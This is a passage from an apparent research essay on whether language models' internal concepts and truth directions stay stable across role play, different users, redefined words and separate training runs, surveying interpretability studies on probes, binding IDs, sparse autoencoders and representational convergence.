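A new probe scored 0.976 where the other had scored 0.328. It also stayed at 0.900 or above on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used. Its training included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, which is close to Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day refitting. Three other differences may explain why it held up while the other probe reversed. It learned from more varied statements, read a token after a full sentence, and was tested on a one-line description of a character instead of a long conversation. von Klinski and colleagues tested only single replies, so an obvious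 next step would be to run their probe on the chakras conversation.

### Playing a part

Lampinen and colleagues favor role play as the explanation for their results. The swings during the argument, the partial recovery after one critical reply and the weak effect of stories all suggest that the scores depend on which character the model is playing. That character can also change over a long conversation without any instruction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) tracked how far three models moved from their usual assistant character. The models moved away most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and were generally stable in conversations about coding.

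But role play doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. These claims scored a little higher than false claims the figure would have rejected, but the probe still classified both as false. The claims were in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own replies. This probably doesn't fully explain why the two studies differ, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the claims in the model's turn.

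They also challenged the models' claims by replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models further trained on a character's answers maintained these false claims only 14.2 per cent of the time, and often backed down while staying in character. The models maintained true claims 64.9 per cent of the time, so they evidently still distinguished the two kinds of claim, although they had stated both as facts.

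Similar tests could distinguish between the explanations of the chakras reversal. Researchers should check whether the direction tracks truth or what the speaker would accept before any long conversation begins. Von Klinski and colleagues separated the two by telling the model that a character privately believes a false sum. If a direction still favours the true sum in that test but reverses after eight turns on chakras, it is harder to argue that it tracked the speaker's views all along.

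To tell a mistake from role play, researchers could fit another probe to true and false replies from many different role-play conversations and apply it to the chakras conversation. If it still separated true replies from false ones, the model would have kept the information while speaking as someone who denies it. They would have to fit this probe in advance and keep it unchanged, because refitting it at every turn could create the appearance of a change or hide a real one. Jayabahu compared a probe that he refitted for each version of a prompt with one that he kept fixed. On one version, both probes scored perfectly on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

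If a state's referent changes, the rest of the model should also use the state differently. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether moving a premise along a truth direction also shifts a conclusion that depends on it. They concluded that such directions play some causal part in inference, although text that shouldn't affect a claim's truth often changed its score too. One could repeat the experiment at the start and end of the chakras conversation. If moving a premise towards the "true" side makes the model accept its consequences both times, the state still has the same role, and the false answers are mistakes or part of an act. If it makes the model reject them at the end, the case for a new referent is much stronger.

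On present evidence, I think the original direction probably never represented truth. The refitted direction may well track what the current speaker would accept, but nobody has directly tested whether it tracks that or truth in these conversations.

### What the theories of reference would say

On the descriptive account, the direction stands for the property that best fits its associations. If only associations active in the current context count, the direction may stand for truth at the start of the conversation and for a spiritual teacher's opinions at the end. If all the associations stored in the weights count, the best fit is a property that covers both situations, so the direction never stood for truth alone. The result depends on which associations count, which the account doesn't specify by itself.

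On the causal-historical account, one conversation can't change where a state came from. But the source of a factuality direction is hard to identify. Someone who writes that sound can't cross a vacuum is referring to sound and vacuums, not to truth. Counting what writers referred to works for Paris, but writers seldom refer to truth itself. Lampinen and colleagues mention a suggestion by Ravfogel and others that truth directions form because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. If so, the source may be texts whose claims belong together, which would include a teacher's claims about chakras.

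On the functional account, what the direction represents depends on what training rewarded. The training text includes writing by flat-earthers as well as physicists, and predicting a flat-earther's next sentence requires tracking what flat-earthers accept. Initial training should therefore favour states that depend on the speaker. Later tuning rewards accurate answers, but it can also reward staying in character when a user requests it. The chakra answers are misrepresentations if tuning gave the direction the function of tracking truth, but correct if its function is to track what the speaker accepts. The scores alone are consistent with either function, although the swings during the argument are easier to explain if the state tracks the speaker.

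### From factuality to Paris

Almost all of this evidence is about properties such as factuality and ethics, or words such as "apple" whose place in a list changes. It applies only partly to a model's concept of a particular city.

The right answer to a question can depend on who is speaking, but which city someone means by "Paris" usually doesn't. A spiritual teacher who says that Paris lies on a line of cosmic energy still means the French capital. Paris also has no opposite for a direction to reverse towards. If the model's internal state for Paris failed, it would become inactive or become active for the wrong place. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues found neurons for particular people and places in the first few layers, whereas the factuality reversals appeared in later layers of Gemma. The ring experiment hints at a similar difference between layers, since "apple" and "orange" kept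 their old positions in an early layer. These results come from different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Suppose a user spends forty messages insisting that Paris is a colony on Mars. A direct test could measure two margins: the gap between true and false answers about Paris along a factuality direction, and the gap between mentions of Paris, France and Paris, Texas along a direction that separated them before the conversation. If only the first margin reversed, the model would most likely be giving false answers about the same city. If the second also disappeared, the model's internal state for Paris, France would no longer reliably indicate that city in the conversation. Whether the state's referent had also changed would depend on which account of reference is used.

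The test would have to distinguish a change in a word's meaning from a change in the model's internal concept. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), instructions such as "letter means mouse" raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 per cent in sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray". The average probability of the ordinary word fell from 18 to 2 per cent. The model may have connected "letter" to its existing concept of a mouse without changing what that concept refers to. If a user makes "Paris" the name of a Martian colony, researchers should therefore also test phrases such as "the French capital", which the user hasn't redefined.

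Some concepts will probably stay more stable than others. When the context gave the days of the week a new order, their trained order remained the main pattern, while unrelated words took on their new positions more completely. This fits the descriptive account's prediction that a model's state for the French capital is harder to change than its state for the town in Texas.

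## Testing stability across users

Users of the same model share its weights and the history of its training text, but each has a separate context, written in their own dialect. Much of what users mean is missing from the context. Someone who types "my sister" has a particular woman in mind, and "here" means the user's location.

Expressions like "I", "here" and "my sister" are *indexical*, so what they refer to depends on who uses them, when and where. Suppose two strangers each open a new chat and type "My sister has just moved here. What should I bring her?" The contexts match, so the activations match, although the messages concern different women and different towns. The model can still suggest a house plant to both strangers, because a good answer doesn't depend on which sister it is. It can't answer "Is it raining here?" unless the context includes a location. Notes that the service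 has stored about the user can supply one, but they are tied to an account, which more than one person may use. If a man borrows his flatmate's account, notes about the flatmate's family could lead the model to write about the wrong sister.

### Two games called football

"Football" usually means soccer in Manchester and American football in Chicago. If a user in each city asks how long a football game lasts, the right answer is 90 minutes for the user in Manchester and 60 minutes of play for the user in Chicago.

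The descriptive and causal-historical accounts agree about this case. Each user's word refers to the game that fits that user's associations, which is also the game people around them were talking about when they learned the word. The functional account applies to the model's states. If training produced a separate state for each game, each state refers to its own game whoever is typing, and the user's dialect affects only which state should be active.

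To activate the right state, the model has to use clues. Suppose 60 per cent of the users who ask this question mean the American game. One message also contains the word "mum", and users who mean association football are ten times as likely to write it. The odds on the American game fall from 1.5 to

$$\frac{60}{40}\times\frac{1}{10} = 0.15,$$

which is a probability of about 13 per cent, so the model should answer 90 minutes. Without any clue, the American answer would be wrong for 40 per cent of users, and it would be better to ask which game they mean. Researchers could test this by keeping the question fixed, changing one clue that comes before it, and checking whether the state active at "football" changes along with the answer.

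### Arthritis in the thigh

In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, but doesn't know that it affects only joints. The man tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor corrects him, and he accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the man had a false belief about arthritis, the same disease the doctor was talking about. In another community, people might use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints that includes the pain in the thigh. A man there with the same body and personal history would have a true belief about this wider group.

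On the causal-historical account, medical usage fixes the referent, because the patient defers to doctors. On the descriptive account, the result depends on which descriptions count. If only the patient's own beliefs about the disease count, he may be talking about the wider group, and then the doctor is talking about a different condition rather than correcting him. A descriptivist can avoid this by including "the disease that doctors call 'arthritis'" among the patient's descriptions. On the functional account, the model's state for arthritis is about the joint disease if training selected it to track that disease, and one user's mistake doesn't change this.

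A model that receives the patient's message has to distinguish what arthritis is from what the patient believes about it. A good reply would explain that arthritis affects joints, so the thigh pain must come from a nearby joint, such as the hip, or have some other source. If the model adjusted the meaning of "arthritis" to suit each user, it would agree that the thigh has arthritis and might suggest the wrong treatment.

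The right response would be different if the user had written, "In my diary I use 'arthritis' for any ache." This user has stipulated a meaning under which "I have arthritis in my thigh" could be true. Unlike the diarist, Burge's patient would accept a correction, but a single message may not reveal which kind of user sent it.

### A bicycle called Gerald

Suppose a user writes, "I call my bicycle Gerald. Gerald has a puncture." The training text mentions many Geralds, but not this bicycle. On the causal-historical account, the user's act of naming fixes the referent, and the name passes directly from the user to the model. On the descriptive account, the name refers to whatever fits the description "the user's bicycle", which only the context supplies.

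The functional account has more difficulty, because training can't have selected a state for tracking Gerald, a bicycle the model had never encountered. Ruth Millikan's example of a chameleon suggests an answer. When a chameleon matches a background that no chameleon has sat on before, its pattern of colours is new, but the pattern still has the function of matching that background, because evolution selected the mechanism that produces such patterns. If training selected a general mechanism for attaching new names to things, a state it produces could likewise have the function of tracking Gerald.

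There is good evidence for a mechanism of this kind. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of the two lives in. They proposed that the model keeps each person together with the right country by adding matching labels, which they call *binding IDs*, to the activations:

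$$h_{\text{person}} = f_E(\text{person}) + b_E(k), \qquad h_{\text{country}} = f_A(\text{country}) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms depend on the particular person and country, and the $b$ terms mark both as members of pair $k$. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

To test the proposal, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the two countries' labels from 500 samples. They added this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand", which should exchange the labels. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob lives in Paris. They did the same for the labels on the people. These are the percentages of answers that matched the original text:

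| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the people's labels | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| Random changes of the same size to both | 97 | 100 |

Swapping one set of labels almost always reversed the answers, and swapping both sets restored them, as we would expect if only the match between labels matters.

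Labels from one task often worked in another. With three people in the text, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated from a different task. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for labels from the original task and 33 per cent for guessing. Labels from a task with longer answers, taken from biographies, gave 47 per cent. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method, so the labels aren't universal.

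A label of this kind connects a name to whatever the current context supplies, so its referent can differ between users without any error. In one user's chat, the label for the first pair may connect "Gerald" to a bicycle, and in another user's chat the same label may connect "Gerald" to an uncle.

### Longer lists of names

Later work found that the labels partly encode order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a part of activation space that mainly encodes the order in which things appear in the text, and showed that changing activations there changes which things the model associates with each other. But order is unreliable for matching things in a long list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) experimentally distinguished the use of order from two other methods.

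In their example, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. Just before it retrieves the answer, the researchers replace the activation at the last token with one from another text. In that text Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The new answer shows what the activation carried:

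- "Jam" means that it carried a position, since Ann comes second in the other text and jam comes second in this one.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name "Ann", which the model then looked up in this text.
- "Pie" means that it carried a pointer to the word "pie" itself.

With 20 groups in the text, position controlled the answers at the beginning and end of the list, but explained only about 20 per cent of them in the middle. There the model relied more on the name and the pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They summarised it in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group $i$, given here in simplified notation:

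$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R].$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the position $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also get some support. The other terms support only the group that contains the name and the group that contains the word pointed to. The formula's predictions matched the model's probabilities with a score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that position works well at the ends of a list and poorly in the middle, though it tested one of the same models.

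A user who names 20 house plants therefore gives the model a harder task than a user with one bicycle. Long conversations may also make the task harder. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler in total between the groups, looking up the name became less effective and position became less precise.

Users also change the facts. If the owner of two bicycles swaps their names, the model has to connect each name to the other bicycle. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies how a model handles a single swap between labelled boxes, which is much simpler than most stories. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), models tend to gather the relevant sentences when asked a question, instead of updating a record of each box as they read. If models track a bicycle named Gerald in the same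 way, there may be no single internal state that represents it throughout the conversation, and researchers who look for one at every mention could miss how the model keeps track of the bicycle.

### What makes training produce such labels?

Millikan's answer requires training to have selected a general mechanism. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) provides some evidence about when this happens. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". When any word could serve as a name or as an attribute, changing the labels switched the answer in 100 per cent of trials. When each word had only one of these roles during training, the rate was 44 per cent. The rate was also low, at 23 per cent, with a vocabulary of five words, but it was close to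 100 per cent with every larger vocabulary.

Varied data apparently encourages the network to learn a method that works for any name, while repetitive data lets it rely on particular words. The network's design mattered less, since even a network without attention reached 100 per cent. Li and Webb used artificial sequences, but the text that large models learn from is far more varied and constantly introduces new names.

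### When "Paris" is a server

A user at a company that names its servers after cities might write, "In this chat, 'Paris' means our backup server." On the causal-historical account, the user has introduced a new name that is spelled like an old one, as when someone names a pet aardvark Napoleon. On the descriptive account, the word refers to the server if the descriptions active in this conversation determine what it refers to. On the functional account, the model's state for the French city is still about the city, so it misrepresents the situation if it is active when the user writes "Paris is down again". The model has to connect the word to the server for this user, while "Paris" continues to refer to the city for everyone else.

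Older models were bad at adopting new definitions of familiar terms. In one task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), models had to redefine π as 462 and give its first digit. In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the series, the largest scored at or below chance. *WinoDict* (2022) tested sentence comprehension after giving familiar words new definitions. Accuracy on one set of questions was 66.1 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent when the words kept their usual meanings and the prompt defined them.

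A model can also give the right answer while the old meaning still has an effect. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this by defining "doctor" as "forest" and asking for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", while the old meaning favours "hospital". A control prompt instead gave the same definition to "class", which has no strong link to either answer. The score for each prompt was

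$$S = \log P(\text{forest}) - \log P(\text{hospital}).$$

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, $S$ was 16.78 with "class" (the control) and 8.03 with "doctor". So "forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" in the control, but only about 3,000 times as probable with "doctor". The model would have answered correctly both times, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

All 11 models in the study showed such an effect on average, and it was generally smaller in larger models. Definitions like "jaguar means car", which resemble the server case, reduced the score by 2.66 on average. Words with stronger old associations caused more interference, except where the new meaning was the opposite of the old one. If this holds for names, "Paris" should be harder to reuse for a server than the name of a little-known town.

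Wang also investigated what was lost inside five small models, using words redefined as their opposites. Copying activations from the control prompt at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question restored almost the whole margin. When the activation for the new meaning came from a different item, the old answer still became less probable, but the margin didn't fully recover. So the model has to keep the new meaning active as well as suppress the old one.

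Later sentences can undo a definition too. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* tested whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would keep using "letter" for a mouse after being told to. One sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", was enough to make the model prefer "mouse" again, although the same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction. If a user calls a server "Paris" and then calls it "the backup server", the model can reasonably do the same, so switching back need not be a failure. When the model had instead learned to use "mouse" for a letter, the sentence about crumbs weakened the new usage without reversing it. By analogy, a pasted email about a holiday in Paris might make the model less inclined to call the server "Paris".

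Models can also follow a definition too readily. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) found that models translating sentences often used a supplied definition even after an instruction to ignore it. When the definition used "may mean" instead of "means", the models relied more on whether the new meaning suited the sentence. If Burge's patient asserts that arthritis means any pain in a limb, a model that treats every definition as a stipulation will adopt his mistake instead of correcting it.

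None of this helps when the definition isn't in the context. For example, a user may paste only a clause from page 40 of a contract that defines "position" on page 2. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-6-astra and two other recent models with and without such definitions. In one contract question, a model answered incorrectly when given only the clause and correctly when the definition was added. Nothing in the clause indicated that the word had a special meaning, so nothing prompted the model to request a definition.

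### Names that a model makes up

Gerald and the backup server got their names from a user. A model can also invent a name for something, in which case its training text can't contain any use of that name for the same thing. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem* in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024).

It is a problem for *bibliotechnism*, their name for the view that language models, like printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They first defend this view against the simpler objection that models also write new sentences. A program that picks words from a book at random can copy a token of "Shakespeare" that still refers to the poet, but if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing. A language model's sentences, by contrast, are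 understandable only because its training text was, so both its words and the way they fit together inherit their meaning from that text.

New names don't fit this explanation. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. In a stronger case, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

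People could still be the source of the reference in some other way, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- Human feedback during tuning might supply it, but models without this tuning also write text that seems meaningful.
- The developers' intentions might supply it. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are and another built an identical model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's invented names referred.
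- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a program could produce the same request by chance, with no user involved.
- Readers might supply it, as on Cappelen and Dever's view. But suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". Listeners could learn about the next day's weather from the sound, yet it wouldn't be the English word.

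Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model itself may intend to refer to Robespierre. They base this on *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if those states explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many situations and is easy to use. "The apple falls because it wants to reach the ground" is not a good explanation, because we can't specify independently when the apple has that desire. But saying that a model believes Lu is a professor of French history lets us predict that it will describe Lu as someone who reads French and teaches students. If models have intentions in this sense, they can introduce names as people do. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this doesn't require consciousness or any particular state inside the model.

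Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that their conclusion depends on a disputed theory of mind. Someone who thinks that an intention requires the right kind of internal cause won't accept that useful predictions are enough to establish one. Models also contradict themselves, and the more often they do, the less their supposed beliefs explain. Bibliotechnists can also accept that most of a model's words refer but deny that its invented names do, a response with which Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy.

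The binding experiments raise a further difficulty for interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald expect detailed explanations of a model's internal workings to remain as impractical for predicting its behaviour as neuroscience is for predicting a person's. But the formula from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is short and predicts very accurately which name the model will pair with which thing, so for that behaviour it competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs. An interpretationist can answer that the formula covers only simple lists, while beliefs help predict what a model will do in many other situations.

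It is also unclear whether GPT-4 had chosen anyone before it wrote the facts. Saint-Just served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the same purge, so most of the description fits him too. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the task with an open model and checking whether its state for Robespierre is already active when it first writes the new name. If it is, and if changing that state changes the facts that follow, the name is connected to Robespierre by more than a description that fits him. If no such state is active, the model may have put together a plausible revolutionary one fact at a time, and the name would refer to Robespierre only if fitting the description is enough for reference.

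### One model, many communities

Even an ordinary word can have an unclear referent when a model has learned it from communities that use it differently. In Britain, "robin" names a small bird whose eggs are pale with reddish speckles. English settlers in America gave the same name to a larger bird with a similar breast, and its eggs are blue. If a model writes "Robins lay blue eggs", the sentence is true of American robins and false of European ones. The causal-historical account connects the word to both birds, because the training text came from both communities. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model's words may often have no definite referent for this reason, but reply that human speakers have the same problem on a smaller scale.

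The reply is right that someone can learn a word from two communities and still use it to refer. A woman who grew up in Leeds and moved to Ohio learned "robin" in both places, as the name of a different bird in each. When she points out a robin in her Ohio garden, the setting makes clear which bird she means. If she writes "I love robins" on a postcard, there may be no definite answer, but the rest of her English still has meaning.

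Someone who uses the word "robin" can usually settle which bird she means by having one in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that a model has no intention that could do this, but its internal states might. If the model has a separate state for each bird, formed mainly by text about that bird, then each state has a definite referent even though the word doesn't. The state that leads the model to write "blue eggs" could then determine which bird the sentence is about. If the model has one state for both birds, its internal concept is indeterminate too. Clustering mentions of "robin", as Sakata and colleagues did for ambiguous names, would help to show whether the model has one state or two. Separate states are more likely for common birds than for obscure ones, because training has more opportunities to reward the distinction.

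The conversation can also settle what the word refers to. A model has learned from far more communities than any person, but it usually writes for one user at a time. If that user has mentioned a garden in Ohio, the model can use "robin" as people in Ohio do. The problem is worst when a model writes for nobody in particular. If someone asks for an encyclopedia entry headed "Robin", with no other context, the model might combine the American bird's eggs with the European bird's size. Nothing about the user, the training text or the description would then determine which bird the entry is about.

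## Testing stability across training runs, updates and time

Two conversations with one model differ only in their text, but a new version of the model can differ in every number that makes up its internal states. Researchers who want to know whether it still has a state for the French city can make three kinds of comparison:

- They can analyse one model twice. The model stays the same, so any difference comes from the analysis.
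- They can compare two models that developers trained separately. Each began from its own random weights, so no direction in one has a ready-made counterpart in the other.
- They can compare one model before and after further training. The later version started from the earlier one's weights, so an old direction may still be in use.

A difference between two models means little until we know how large a difference the analysis produces on its own.

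### One model, two dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model's activations, in the same order, and changed only the seed. Each feature in an autoencoder has one direction for detecting it and another for adding it back when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. For each of these two kinds of direction, they paired the features of one autoencoder with those of another so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible overall. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

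Two dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of about 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent of about 131,000. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, each trained with a different seed, about 35 per cent of the features in one had no match in any of the others. Some unshared features look sensible. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its supposed match was active on short strings inside longer words.

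Suppose an autoencoder trained with one seed has a feature for Paris and an autoencoder trained with another seed does not. The language model's state for Paris can't have changed, because both autoencoders were trained on the same activations from the same model. The autoencoder's design also makes a large difference to how often features reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared designs at one layer of GPT-2. When the autoencoder kept only the 64 strongest features for each token, about 10 per cent of features reappeared in at most one run in twenty. When training instead penalised the features' total strength, the figure was below 1 per cent, but the reconstruction was less accurate.

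For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders of the first design. About half the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs. The features that hardly ever reappeared weren't just noise, because together they covered much the same part of activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder has features along $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has features along

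$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The largest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, just under 0.7, so no feature recurs, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which shared only two dimensions. The autoencoders found the other 80 nearly every time, but those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. I think this is the best reason to attribute the instability to the autoencoders, since the 20 features existed by construction. In a real model, though, there may be regions where nothing singles out one set of axes, so there is no fact about which features are the model's own.

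Removing unstable features did much less harm to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones. The unstable ones also more often responded to spelling, such as a particular string of letters. A feature active on both "Paris" and "the French capital" is therefore more likely to be stable, although the experiment didn't test this. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable features became rare, so stability does seem to reflect something the model learned.

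Training an autoencoder on more data makes its features more stable, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the share of features matching the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's at 25 million tokens, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately before its features have settled.

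The two runs that Ghosh and colleagues compare probably began from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs they list, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. Runs with different seeds might well agree less.

Even two features with the same direction may not do the same job. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on models that process images, by removing a feature, separately removing its partner from another seed, and comparing the effects on the model's output. The effects were nearly the same for between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. They were never nearly the same when Li shuffled the pairs. At the layer itself, the mismatch is

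$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ measures how well the features' strengths match across parts of the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $c$ and $r$ are both 1 but $\rho$ is 0.6, the error is 0.8, far above Li's limit of 0.25. In a language model, two "Paris" features could similarly share a direction while only one of them was active on "the French capital".

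### Two models trained separately

When two models have unrelated directions, researchers can compare how each arranges the same material. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used three small models of the same design, one trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its training language. They used half of the roughly 1,650 sentences to find the rotation that best lined up one model's activations with another's, then tested it on the other half.

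The correlation was about 0.05 higher than in untrained models at the first layer and up to 0.15 higher at later layers. This agreement is modest, but each model had learned only to predict words in its own language. The comparison with untrained models is important because translations share more than meaning, such as sentence length, since a long English sentence is usually long in French too.

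Zada and colleagues also used brain scans of 113 people who had listened to the story in one of the three languages. For each listener, they fitted a model that predicted brain activity from the activations for that listener's language, and compared its predictions with the brain activity of people who had heard the story in another language. These predictions were only slightly less accurate than predictions within one language, and they succeeded in largely the same brain regions. The language models' activations evidently capture something about the story that stays the same in translation.

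*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) compared individual features in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It matched features that were active on the same text, then compared how the two sets were arranged. Similarity reached 0.73 in the middle layers on a measure that allows for rotation and stretching, while randomly paired features scored below 0.04. On a stricter measure, based on the distances between features, similarity reached only 0.22.

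Agreement also varied by topic. Features about countries and people combined scored 0.03 on the more lenient measure, below the 0.13 for random pairs. Son and colleagues suggest that the models seldom group these topics in training. However, this score came from a different pair of layers than the scores for combinations that matched well, such as nature and people.

Different models may represent the same distinctions at different layers. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) searched two code-writing models for neurons that responded to programming constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops. To separate each construct from its keyword, Wilam excluded neurons that were also active when the keyword appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The constructs ranked broadly alike in the two models by their share of such neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.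 But the share was highest around layers 17 to 19 in one model and at layers 6 to 7 in the other. With only two models, the study can't establish what causes the difference, but it shows why a researcher who finds a state for Paris at layer 6 of one model shouldn't expect to find it at layer 6 of another.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, they converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text are like shadows of one world, so models that learn from either should come to represent that world in similar ways. The paper also argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which leaves general-purpose models less room to differ.

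They measured agreement by whether two models give the same things the same neighbours. Here are invented results for five places, with two neighbours each:

| Place | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Lyon, Warsaw | Lyon, Houston | 1 |
| Lyon | Paris, Warsaw | Paris, Houston | 1 |
| Warsaw | Paris, Lyon | Lyon, Paris | 2 |
| Dallas | Houston, Warsaw | Houston, Paris | 1 |
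| Houston | Dallas, Warsaw | Dallas, Paris | 1 |

If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, the score for $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k} = \frac{6}{5\times 2} = 0.6.$$

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike in which images they represented as similar. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Language models that predicted text better represented the captions in an arrangement more like the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

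The 0.6 in the example is only slightly above chance, because unrelated models would score $k/(n-1) = 0.5$ on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that chance agreement distorted some of the evidence. With 1,024 pictures and 10 neighbours each, the neighbour score's chance level is only about 0.01. But for measures that compare the whole arrangement at once, the chance level rises with the number of dimensions in the activations, so larger models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

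To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the score, including the search for the best layers. They took as a threshold $\tau$ the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

or to zero if $s$ was below $\tau$. If $s$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is only 0.17.

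After the correction, the correlation between agreement and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. The models agreed on which items were close together but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are neighbours.

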